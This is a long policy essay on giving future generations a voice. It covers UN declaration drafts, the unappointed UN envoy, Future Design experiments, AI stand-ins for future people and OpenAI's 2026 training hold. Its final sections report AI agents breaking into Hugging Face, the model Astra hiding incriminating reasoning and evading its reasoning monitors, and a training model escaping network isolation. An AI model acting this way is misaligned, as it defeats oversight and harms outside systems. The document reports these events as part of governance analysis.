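Judges and officials often treat declarations as evidence of what governments think they ought to do. The International Court of Justice already uses fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting binding law, and the Declaration gives lawyers another text to cite. Governments agree in it to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations, which gives those generations a form of moral standing but no say in decisions and no way to bring a case in court.

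### How the wording changed

Diplomats from Jamaica and the Netherlands led the negotiations. The table compares the adopted text with the UN's *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, from March 2024, and two later versions, *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* and *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*.

| Subject | First draft | Second revision | Third revision | Adopted text |
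|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving | A right of future generations | An opportunity | An opportunity | An opportunity |
| Health | A right of future generations | A right of future generations | A right, for the benefit of present and future generations | Same as third revision |
| Technology | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | "Safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" | "Responsible and ethical use" | "Responsible and ethical use" |
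| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "A safer world without nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned |
| Special envoy | "Encourage" an appointment (one option) | "Request" an appointment (one option) | "Take note" of the proposal | "Take note" of the proposal |
| Review | Every five years (one option) | Every five years (one option) | One meeting, in the 2028–29 session | One meeting, in the 2028–29 session |

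Negotiators removed the rights of future generations from the draft Declaration in two steps. Some governments may have preferred the word "interests" because they feared lawsuits. They could also have sincerely doubted that unborn people have rights now, which Germany's constitutional court and many philosophers deny. The change matters less for extinction than it seems, because even the first draft gave those rights only to people who would "eventually inherit this planet", which excludes anyone who would never be born because of extinction.

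In the first draft, governments warned that ignoring present challenges would "compound harm to future generations". In the corresponding sentence of the adopted text, they recognise only the challenges and risks "faced by present generations".

The changes on technology matter more for AI. The negotiators replaced "safe, secure and trustworthy", the phrase the General Assembly used in its first resolution on AI in March 2024, with softer words about ethics. They also removed a promise to manage the risks of new technologies "in a constructive and safe manner" and a reference to the Global Digital Compact. As a result, nothing in the Declaration connects it to the other annex that member states adopted the same day, which dealt with AI.

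The line about nuclear weapons was the only one in these four versions that named a technology that could destroy civilisation. Its removal may mean little, since the Pact itself contains separate commitments on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025).

Not every change to the early drafts was a loss. Those drafts listed the envoy and the reviews as options for governments to choose from. In the adopted text, governments committed to one review and asked the Secretary-General for a progress report. They also added passages on families and disabled people, and separate pledges for Indigenous peoples and migrants. In an oddly worded passage, governments support the full participation of disabled people "of present and future generations", including in decision-making. This is the only sentence that offers future people any part in decisions,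 and it can only mean that they should take part once they are born.

### The envoy nobody has appointed

Guterres first proposed an envoy in a 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*. In October 2024 his policy chief, Guy Ryder, told a conference in Hamburg that the appointment would come "in the coming weeks", according to Daniella Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026). Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, supports the idea. In March 2025 Guterres was still promising to make the appointment later that year.

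In December 2024 member states approved $2.9 million of the $8.5 million Guterres wanted to start work on the Pact, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. In his May 2025 foreword to the UN's *Proposed programme budget for 2026*, he nevertheless asked for the envoy's office to have a share of the regular budget, to which every member state contributes.

In June 2025 the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a panel that the General Assembly appoints to examine the UN's spending plans, blocked the envoy's post. Guterres had asked to create it at the rank of under-secretary-general, one of the highest in the organisation. UN rules require the committee's agreement for posts that senior, even when donors pay. Donors would have paid for this one at first, according to the UN's *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget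 for 2026* (2025), although Tilbury writes that the committee "declined to fund" the envoy, which suggests a dispute about money.

The cost to the regular budget would also have been small. For 2026 Guterres had planned an office of five people costing $1,062,800, or about 0.03% of the budget he first proposed. Some on the committee may have seen the donors' money as a first step toward regular budget funding, since he was already asking to move the staff onto that budget the following year. They may also have thought it was a bad time to add another senior official.

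The timing was bad. In September 2025 Guterres proposed cutting the UN's regular budget by 15% and its posts by almost 19%, and he withdrew the envoy's office in the same document. In IPI Global Observatory's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*, Adam Day of the United Nations University blamed the cuts largely on the loss of American funding. (UN80 is Guterres's programme of reforms and savings.) The committee largely accepted the savings themselves. Its main report on the revised budget changed the total by less than $5 million, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80* (2025).

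Guterres still thinks an envoy would be the most effective arrangement. The UN's *Paragraph 32(a)*, a web page that tracks the promise, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the reforms and the UN's finances. It lists the preparation of the envoy's terms of reference and budget as "completed".

The committee could easily refuse because governments had never endorsed the envoy. They had only taken note of Guterres's proposal, and the General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Stronger wording can make a difference. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked Guterres for a plan to make his existing technology envoy's office permanent, and the new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has its own place in the 2026 budget. That office also had the advantage of existing staff, which the envoy for future generations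 lacked.

The envoy would have helped governments carry out the Declaration when they asked, and encouraged long-term thinking inside the UN, but would have had no power to delay anything. *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, by the School of International Futures (SOIF), a charity that campaigns for the post, presents it as a point of coordination. Day hoped an envoy could speak up for small countries and young people, but he admitted that the envoy could not force governments to be more ambitious.

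Israel and Hungary lost offices for future generations that had real powers, but governments also declined to create the proposed UN envoy, which would have had none. This weakens the idea that such offices survive by being harmless. An adviser who threatens nobody may also lack supporters who will defend the post when budgets shrink.

According to Tilbury, Guterres's office had the task of setting up a network of contacts for future generations across UN bodies, with a first meeting planned for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands also formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations to keep governments interested. At a discussion in July 2026, Kenya's deputy representative again argued for an envoy, according to SOIF's *HLPF DFG Dialogue July 2026 Summary of Discussions* (2026).

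### The next Secretary-General and the 2028 review

The envoy is Guterres's own proposal, and his term ends on 31 December 2026 (Massoud 2026, *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit*). His successor could drop the proposal without breaking any promise governments made.

In late November, Guterres's successor as Secretary-General was still undecided. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and any of its five permanent members can veto a name. After eight secret straw polls, eight candidates remained and the permanent members had not agreed on any. On 5 November Rebeca Grynspan, a Costa Rican who leads the UN's trade and development body, had 12 votes in favour and three against, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Cuộc đua Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc bế tắc*, a Vietnamese report based on Reuters. The UN Charter has no rule for a vacancy in the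 post, so members might have to extend Guterres's term or find a stand-in.

No candidate for Secretary-General appears to have publicly promised to appoint an envoy, and pressure from the most powerful members works against one. On 19 November the United States, Russia and China jointly committed to reforming the UN so that it responds better to global challenges and keeps to its basic mission of peace and security, according to VietNamNet's *Liên Hợp Quốc lên phương án ứng phó nguy cơ khuyết ghế*. In January, Washington had told its agencies to stop supporting 31 UN bodies, as far as the law allowed. A new Secretary-General who wanted an envoy might have to give the job to an existing official.

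The next fixed date is the General Assembly's review of the Declaration, which Tilbury expects at the start of the session that opens in September 2028. Governments will receive a report from the Secretary-General and describe what they have done to carry out the Declaration. They could also use the meeting to say that its promises on technology cover catastrophic risks from AI, which would require no spending and would give campaigners a clear text to quote. But the meeting is meant to review how governments have carried out existing promises, and proposing new ones might reopen the arguments of 2024.

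### The European Commission's strategy

The European Commission moved faster, adopting its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026 and presenting it as the European Union's contribution to the Pact. Glenn Micallef, the commissioner responsible for youth, culture and sport, is in charge of the strategy. Tilbury, who advises the Commission, contrasts the stalled proposal for a UN envoy with the strategy, which has a named official and a promised progress report in early 2028.

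She says officials will use forecasting more and assess how proposals affect different generations. The strategy also covers education, jobs, housing, health care, inherited wealth and regions in decline, and the Commission promises to finish an index of inequality between generations. An existing "Youth Check", which screens major proposals for their effects on young people, will become part of the EU's formal rules for preparing laws.

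Most of this concerns fairness between people who are already alive. A Youth Check can show the Commission how a pension reform would affect a 20-year-old, who can also vote against it. The Commission does ask whether today's decisions are fair to those who will live with their consequences. That question covers people born in 2090 if they face a debt or a hotter climate, but extinction would leave nobody to live with the consequences.

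Tilbury's summary of the strategy does not mention AI. The EU's power over AI developers comes from a separate law, the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information from the makers of the most capable models and fine them if they fail to assess and reduce serious risks. A different part of the Commission enforces the Act. The assessments of effects on later generations could become useful for AI if officials applied them when revising the Act or its guidance. Micallef would then have an official reason to ask what the rules would do for people not yet born.

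### The UN's work on AI

In the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it. The closing paragraphs, reproduced in the UN's *Dichiarazione sulle future generazioni*, give the UN's economic and social bodies the job of reviewing progress in closing digital divides, and give the Human Rights Council a follow-up role within its existing mandate. The envoy for future generations might have filled a gap in this arrangement by asking the scientific panel to consider risks that fall mainly on people not yet born.

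The dialogue met in July 2026. Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office introduced one group of sessions, which dealt with human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight, according to the UN transcript. None of these themes refers explicitly to future people. Human oversight still matters to them, because a system that nobody could switch off would govern them as well as the living. But someone at the meeting could have argued for oversight on behalf of the living alone, without mentioning the unborn.

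Opening a session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said he shared industry insiders' fears that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity", according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). The half-hour speech, recorded in UN Geneva's *HRC63* (2026), also covered wars. Türk called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety, Reuters reported. He also promised to press the companies directly within days, and a letter to developers followed. The letter has some moral authority but is only advice, because the High Commissioner cannot give companies orders.

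Türk did not explain what the existential risk was. A spokesperson for his office said that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. She cited as an example the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. These are grave dangers for living people, and damaged democratic institutions could also burden later generations, but none of these dangers is extinction.

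His office also gives him a weaker basis for representing the unborn than for representing the living. His job is to defend human rights, and governments had just removed the rights of future generations from the Declaration. He could cite the passages on AI in the Maastricht Principles, but the Principles bind no government.

Türk's proposals might benefit future people even if nobody represented them. He wanted the countries that host AI developers to agree on "red lines", and a ban on anything likely to end humanity would protect every later generation. Red lines work less well for smaller risks. If governments agreed that no company could launch a system with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and somebody could measure this, a company whose system stood at 1% could launch it even if another year of testing would cut the risk to 0.5%. By the earlier arithmetic, that reduction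 is slightly too small to justify a year's wait for people alive today, so they would have no reason to set a lower limit. Later generations would gain far more from the wait than they lost, but nobody in the negotiations would have the job of asking for it.

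## Asking living people to decide as if they were future people

One way to fill that gap is for the organisers of a meeting to tell some members to speak for a later generation while the rest speak for themselves. A group of Japanese researchers around the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo calls this Future Design, and Saijo calls the people with this role an "imaginary future generation". Saijo's (2022) overview of the method, in *Future Design for Sustainable Nature and Societies*, builds on what he calls futurability, the satisfaction people get from giving something up for those who come later. He thinks well-designed institutions can bring it out.

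A living person asked to decide as if she were a future person has no better right to speak for the unborn than any other proxy. But researchers can measure whether she changes a decision, which nobody has managed to do for the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales.

### The Kochi experiment

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2014 experiment with 210 students at Kochi University of Technology, arranged in twelve chains of three-person groups. Each group had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen and agree how to split the money. Taking the larger sum reduced both amounts offered to the next group by 900 yen, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged. If every group took the larger sum, nothing would be left for the fifth group.

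In seven of the chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate for the groups that came later. Her pay still came out of her group's money, so negotiating well for later groups reduced what she earned.

Groups with a proxy for future people chose the smaller, sustainable sum 60% of the time (21 of 35), against 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one. The proxies also seem to have persuaded other members. Of the ordinary members who sat with a proxy, 54% ended up in favour of the smaller sum, roughly twice the share in chains without one. But ten of the 33 proxies whose final opinion was clear supported the larger sum, against the interests of the people they represented, for a gain of about 300 yen (three dollars) each.

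Nearly all the gain came from groups with at least one member who showed little concern for other people's payoffs in a separate test. Thirteen of 21 such groups chose sustainably with a proxy, compared with none of nine without one. The proxy made little difference in groups whose three members were all generous.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Kamijo and colleagues counted each group as a separate result, although every group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. This reference calculates that, if the twelve whole chains are compared instead, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Kamijo and colleagues also acknowledge that Japanese students may have done what they thought their professors wanted, and that participants could see later players in the waiting room.

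### Failure in Dhaka, and a stronger method

Saijo and two colleagues ran the game in Bangladesh. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (2017) reports that villagers chose sustainably far more often than city people, and that a proxy did not help in the city. In a later working paper, *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution* (2023), Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo compared those city results with a new method they call "future ahead and back".

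In the new method, all three members first imagine that they are the next group, rather than anyone acting as a proxy throughout the discussion. They spend up to five minutes deciding what they would like their predecessors to do, then return to their real position and choose. If the two answers differ, they decide by secret vote.

| Place and method | Groups | Chose sustainably |
|---|---|---|
| Kochi, ordinary discussion | 25 | 28% |
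| Kochi, one member speaks for later groups | 35 | 60% |
| Dhaka, ordinary discussion | 42 | 31% |
| Dhaka, one member speaks for later groups | 42 | 29% |
| Dhaka, everyone first plays the next group | 48 | 81% |

The sustainable choice cost each person in Dhaka about 60 taka, roughly a ninth of an average household's daily income. About 77% of the players there had put themselves first in a separate test, so a lone proxy was probably outnumbered, which may explain why having one made no difference. With the new method, 80% of groups chose sustainably even when all three members had put themselves first in that test.

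This result is striking, and I would like to see somebody repeat it. The researchers ran the new method in mid-2016, more than a year after the other sessions, so they did not assign people at random between the old methods and the new one. Also, only the new method included the secret vote. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) provide some support in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, where they found that imagining the position of later players also helped when each person decided alone.

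The Japanese group has also tried the original idea on real policy. In *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations*, Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2017) describe what they call the first attempt in a municipality, the town of Yahaba in northern Japan. In trials of this kind, some residents speak for a later generation, others speak for the present one, and the two sides work out a plan for the town together. The participants know the town, and many probably expect their grandchildren to live there. But a town plan, unlike a game, has no clear sustainable option. If the imaginary residents argue for new water pipes and the real residents of 2060 would have preferred a school, nobody will find out for decades.

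### Letting a majority bind everyone

In a game, a voting rule protected later players better than any proxy has, without anyone speaking for them. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes the game, in which five people share a pool of 100 units and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next five people. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80% chance that another follows.

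When each player decided alone, 68% took no more than their fair share of ten units. But if one person took 20 while the other four took ten, the total came to 60, which was too much to keep the pool full. Only four of the 18 pools that continued to a second group were still full when it arrived, and none was full for a fourth. Hauser and colleagues then asked each player to propose an amount, and gave everyone the middle proposal. All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted.

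The arithmetic shows why. If 68% of people are moderate, a group of five has only about a 15% chance of containing no greedy member, but an 81% chance of containing at least three moderate ones, who can outvote the rest. Voting also changed behaviour. The share of moderate players rose to 88%, perhaps because people no longer feared that somebody else would empty the pool anyway, and at that level the chance of a moderate majority is almost 99%. (These are this reference's figures, and they treat the players as independent.)

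The rule protects later groups only when most people are moderate. If just 23% of people were moderate, as the separate test in Dhaka might suggest, about one group in twelve would have a moderate majority.

The vote also has to bind everyone. In another version of the game, three of the five players voted and the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated long chains from the players' real choices, and only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases. An agreement on AI has the same weakness if some developers have not joined it or if nobody can enforce it.

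Hauser's players knew exactly how much they could take, but nobody knows how much risk an AI system carries. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) set the limit at 40 units and told some players only that it lay between 30 and 50. Voting still protected the pools. This is encouraging, but nobody can estimate AI risk even that precisely, and informed people disagree about whether the danger is large or negligible. Balmford and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which electing representatives to decide for them made groups cooperate less. So voting directly on a decision may protect later people better than electing someone to make it.

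### Whether caring about later people changes what people support

Hauser's result depends on how many living people already care about those who come later. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence, existential risk and equity* that medical ethics needs to take several generations into account when dealing with AI. Some critics of this kind of work fear that concern for the distant future will draw attention away from people who need help now.

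If a survey found that people who care more about future generations also want stronger action on AI risk, a proxy for those generations could reasonably be encouraged to have allies among the living. But people who expect AI to cause extinction also expect it to kill them, so they have a selfish reason to want action. The correlation also would not show that making people care more about future generations increases their support for action.

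The best test of that second point is about climate change. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, randomly assigned American parents to read a factual report about life in 2050, a letter from a stranger living then, or a letter that seemed to come from their own child and used the child's name and home town. A language model wrote the letters. Each text described one future with strong climate policy and one without.

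Among the 1,654 parents who read about both futures, the letters increased empathy for future generations but did not measurably change support for climate policies. The parents also received 50 cents, which they could give to a tree-planting charity. Those who had read a letter gave more often, by three or four percentage points, but chance could easily explain the difference. Letters from the reader's own child did no better than letters from a stranger, and both kinds made the better future seem less likely.

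More parents seem to have given up on the letters than on the report. Of those who read both futures, 659 had the report, while 515 and 480 had the two letters. The parents who finished a letter may differ from those who finished the report, which would weaken the comparison.

The Dhaka method worked and the letters did not, although both try to make later people vivid. In Dhaka, the players had to act as the later people and say what those people wanted just before making a choice that cost the players money, whereas reading a letter, even a moving one, did not commit anyone to anything.

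### Building the exercise into government

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill want governments to adopt lasting versions of these ideas. Cargill and John (2021) summarise the proposals in the introduction to *The Long View*, the book that contains them. John and MacAskill blame short-sighted politics on uncertainty, bias, electoral incentives, and time inconsistency, the tendency to make a sensible long-term plan and then drop it when it requires sacrifices. They propose four reforms.

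One proposal is a set of government research institutions and archivists that would give officials better forecasts and a record of how earlier forecasts turned out. Another is the posterity impact assessment, a statement of how a proposed law would affect later generations. For an AI bill, it could estimate how the bill would change the chance that those generations exist. But officials can write such a statement without changing their minds, much as some Welsh public bodies learned the vocabulary of the 2015 Act and carried on as before. The Dhaka method suggests that decision-makers should write the statement themselves, as if they were later citizens, before they vote.

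John and MacAskill also propose futures assemblies, which are citizens' assemblies asked to consider later generations. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. All members would have the same task, as in Dhaka, so no lone proxy would face a hostile majority. Members would not need to please voters either. They would still have present interests of their own, since they or their parents might need a new drug.

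The strongest proposal is a chamber of parliament that would consider laws on behalf of future generations. No country has tried one with real power, and members of Israel's parliament resented even a commissioner who could delay bills. The Kochi experiment gives another reason for doubt. Three in ten proxies abandoned the future people they represented for three dollars, so members of a chamber would need strong protection from lobbying by some of the richest companies in the world. A chamber could still work with some disloyal members, since it would need only a loyal majority.

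### Language models as future people

Stanford PACS's *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* describes "AI Voice", a proposal by Konstantin Scheuermann and Angela Aristidou in which a generative AI model states the concerns of absent parties such as the environment and future generations. The European Commission tried something similar at a workshop reported in EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026). Participants searched four backpacks supposedly left behind by citizens of the future, then held AI-powered conversations with young Europeans from 2040. Any of those Europeans older than 14 would already be alive today.

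A model costs little to run, doesn't tire, and gains nothing from an early launch. Unlike the students in Kochi, it also gets no share of the money. But it is hard to know whether it represents anyone. Researchers usually judge such a model as a delegate, by how well it predicts what real people say. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts this role with that of a trustee, who acts in people's long-term interests even when they would currently choose something else. For people in 2090, a model can only be a trustee, because they have no opinions yet for it to copy.

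Models do poorly as stand-ins even for living citizens. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports an experiment with AI agents modelled on real participants in a public deliberation. The agents' opinions changed differently from the participants', and much of the agents' change could happen without any discussion between them. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that language models lack the variety of viewpoints that makes human deliberation useful, and that their opinions tend to drift back towards a default position during a discussion. If models misjudge living people, there is little reason to trust them to represent future people, whom researchers cannot question to check the results.

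*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* suggests that the agents are more promising as a way to bring out arguments for people to consider. A model could perhaps point out to a board of directors that its members had discussed patients and shareholders but nobody born after 2040. This would be useful even if the model did not know what those people would want.

Using AI models to speak for future people creates a conflict of interest when the decision is about AI, because the companies whose decisions are at issue own the most capable models. If a developer's own model, speaking as a citizen of 2090, advised the developer to go ahead with the next one, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that training had biased the advice. An independent body could use an older model or one from a rival, though the rival might prefer advice that slowed the developer down.

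### What a game about extinction would need

Speaking as a citizen of 2090 presupposes that humanity survived until then, whether the speaker is a student, a councillor or a machine. This does no harm in decisions about water pipes, but in decisions about extinction it leaves out the outcome that matters. A group that spends an hour imagining the complaints of its descendants may even start to assume that those descendants will exist.

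The later players in all these games also really exist. In Balmford's experiment, 316 people read the instructions, answered the test questions and then learned that an earlier group had emptied their pool. They still received 75 cents for taking part. A player who leaves something in the pool may be thinking of people like them, who will take part whatever she does. She might feel differently about people whom extinction would prevent from ever existing.

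Researchers could bring the game closer to the extinction case by changing one rule, so that if a group took too much, the game would end and no other group would be invited. Players would then be deciding whether later people got a turn, rather than what those people found when their turn came, as in the usual version. If players showed the same restraint in both versions, that would be some evidence that people care about whether they have successors as well as how those successors fare. No laboratory experiment could fully reproduce extinction, because the people who were not invited would still exist and would have lost only a chance to earn a dollar.

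Students in the Kochi games could also be selfish without risk. A student who took the larger sum knew she would be paid, but a developer who launches too early may die along with everyone else. The loss to later groups was also certain in Kochi, while the argument over AI is about small changes in probability. A better test would let a group take a prize now, with a 1% chance that everyone, including the group itself, ends up with nothing, or wait an hour for the same prize while the risk fell to 0.5%. People who thought only of themselves would often refuse to wait. The test would show how many would wait if a long line of other groups depended on it, and whether asking them to speak as the last group in the line before choosing would change their minds.

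Even experiments in which people give up a dollar or an hour for a stranger would tell us little about the people with most to lose from a delay, because the sacrifice is so small. Someone with motor neurone disease who agreed to a two-year pause might be giving up her life, and no experiment could fairly ask her to do that.

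## What a proxy would need in order to affect an AI developer's decision

Nobody has yet put a proxy for future generations in front of a company that was about to train a more capable model. In August 2026, however, OpenAI made a decision that a proxy might have wanted to influence, and it published more about it than developers usually do. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, and restarted the run on 28 August. Its main worry was that its models were becoming dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI did not describe the risk as one of extinction, so the case can only test whether its procedure would have given a proxy a hearing. But a proxy who could not have got a hearing here would do no better over extinction risk if companies kept deciding the same way.

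### OpenAI's hold and restart

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and paused some training for two weeks. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced this the next day and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

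On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the hold on its largest run in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wanted to train and test smaller models first, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended. The company was therefore concerned about misalignment as well as hacking. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had restarted the run four days earlier, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

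OpenAI did not say who decided on the hold or the restart. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, therefore probably made both decisions, but this is an inference from a framework that deals mostly with releases and that OpenAI was rewriting in August.

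A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra's release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing what Astra could do. But it did not mention consulting anyone outside the company about restarting the training run, and the public found out only afterwards.

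Two later developments would have interested a proxy. On 3 September, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors that read this reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had made those monitors one of its three main safeguards during training. On 20 September, a model in training got past the network isolation through a configuration flaw and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It is unclear whether the breach happened in the run that OpenAI restarted in August. But the company had strengthened its network isolation before restarting that run, and the isolation failed just over three weeks after the restart.

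### What the existing kinds of office could have done

Suppose that the United States had created offices like those in Wales and Hungary, each covering AI, and that the UN had appointed its envoy.

An official with the Welsh commissioner's powers would have learned of the hold from OpenAI's website. She could have written to Altman, but he would not have had to answer. Her strongest power, the formal review, applies only to public bodies and takes months, and the hold ended ten days after it became public. She would have done better to ask the government, which a Welsh-style law does cover, what OpenAI had told the White House and whether officials had asked about the training run. If she had opened a review, the officials would have had to reply, but she still could not have stopped the restart.

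The Hungarian office's original powers would have achieved more, because Sándor Fülöp could get a court ruling within eight days if a company withheld documents. If he had asked OpenAI for its safety tests on 18 August and it had refused immediately, a court could have ordered it to hand them over by the 26th. He would then have had two days to read them, without knowing how little time he had.

To stop the run, Fülöp would have had to call on OpenAI to halt, give it at least five days to reply, and then ask a court for a ban. That procedure was for illegal damage to the environment, and no American law appears to have forbidden OpenAI from restarting. So his powers would probably have let him obtain the documents but not delay the run.

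A UN envoy could have made a speech or written to the company, as the UN's human rights chief did in September. She could also have asked questions on behalf of governments that had heard about the hold only from the news, but her planned staff of five would have had trouble judging the answers.

| What a proxy would need | Wales | Hungary, 2008–2011 | Proposed UN envoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential evidence | From public bodies, in a formal review | From companies too, through a court if necessary | No |
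| Staff able to assess AI training | No | No, but 35 staff, including scientists | No |
| Power over private firms | No | Over polluters | No |
| Notice before a decision | No general right | On draft laws, though ministers often ignored it | No |
| Written reasons | From public bodies | Yes, within 30 days | No |
| Delay | No | By asking a court or another authority | No |
| Secure tenure | Seven-year term, but the government controls the budget | Six-year term, but parliament merged the office after four | Nobody ever held the post |
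| Reach across borders | No | No | Yes, but only to advise |

### Seeing the evidence

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that test AI systems, one of which, METR, will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A proxy would have wanted to know about this kind of run in August, so it is useful to see how much the assessors may learn.

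OpenAI's four assessors can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. But they have no access to the company's internal messages, and only two of them seem able to speak to employees, according to a researcher in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having any serious conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

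Apollo, which assesses OpenAI, may not publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes these terms. They are fairly good for a voluntary arrangement, since Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. But OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the questions, and it could choose others next year. A proxy for future generations would need a legal right to the same access and to interview anyone.

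A proxy would also need to protect the people who talked to her. OpenAI fired three safety employees before it announced the programme. One of them had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees would think about them before answering a proxy's questions.

A proxy would need staff who can understand the documents it receives. Apollo is sending a team of six to one company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice. An office that gave the same attention to five companies at once would need about 30 specialists for this question alone, nearly as many people as Fülöp's whole staff, and would have to compete with the developers to hire them. Borrowing staff from a body like the British AI Security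 Institute would be cheaper, but the proxy would then depend on the government that employed them.

### Getting in before the decision

Governments already have some authority over AI developers, and a proxy could use it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks in order to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's AI Act. The Californian law also requires the largest developers to send state officials regular summaries of the risks they see in using their own models internally. A legislature could require them to send the proxy a copy. California also sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported.

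Timing is the harder problem. OpenAI concluded one night that Astra might be dangerous and announced it the next day, and consultation should not slow a company that is trying to stop a run. The right to be consulted would therefore be most useful before a large run starts or restarts. If a pause seemed likely to help a more careless rival, the proxy could say so during the pause.

A company would need to know in advance which training runs were covered. OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But the company's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' scores are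 hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures.

A law could instead cover any run that a company has put on hold for safety reasons. That would have caught OpenAI's run without any measurement, but it would punish companies for admitting to a hold, and some would stop admitting it. A threshold based on a run's computing power is cruder but harder to avoid. Lawmakers could start with that threshold and add measures of capability when outsiders can check them.

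### Reasons and short delays

OpenAI has argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls the ideal version a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, as used in the nuclear and aviation industries. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. But its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the advisory group "may" review these judgements and does not specify who must review them.

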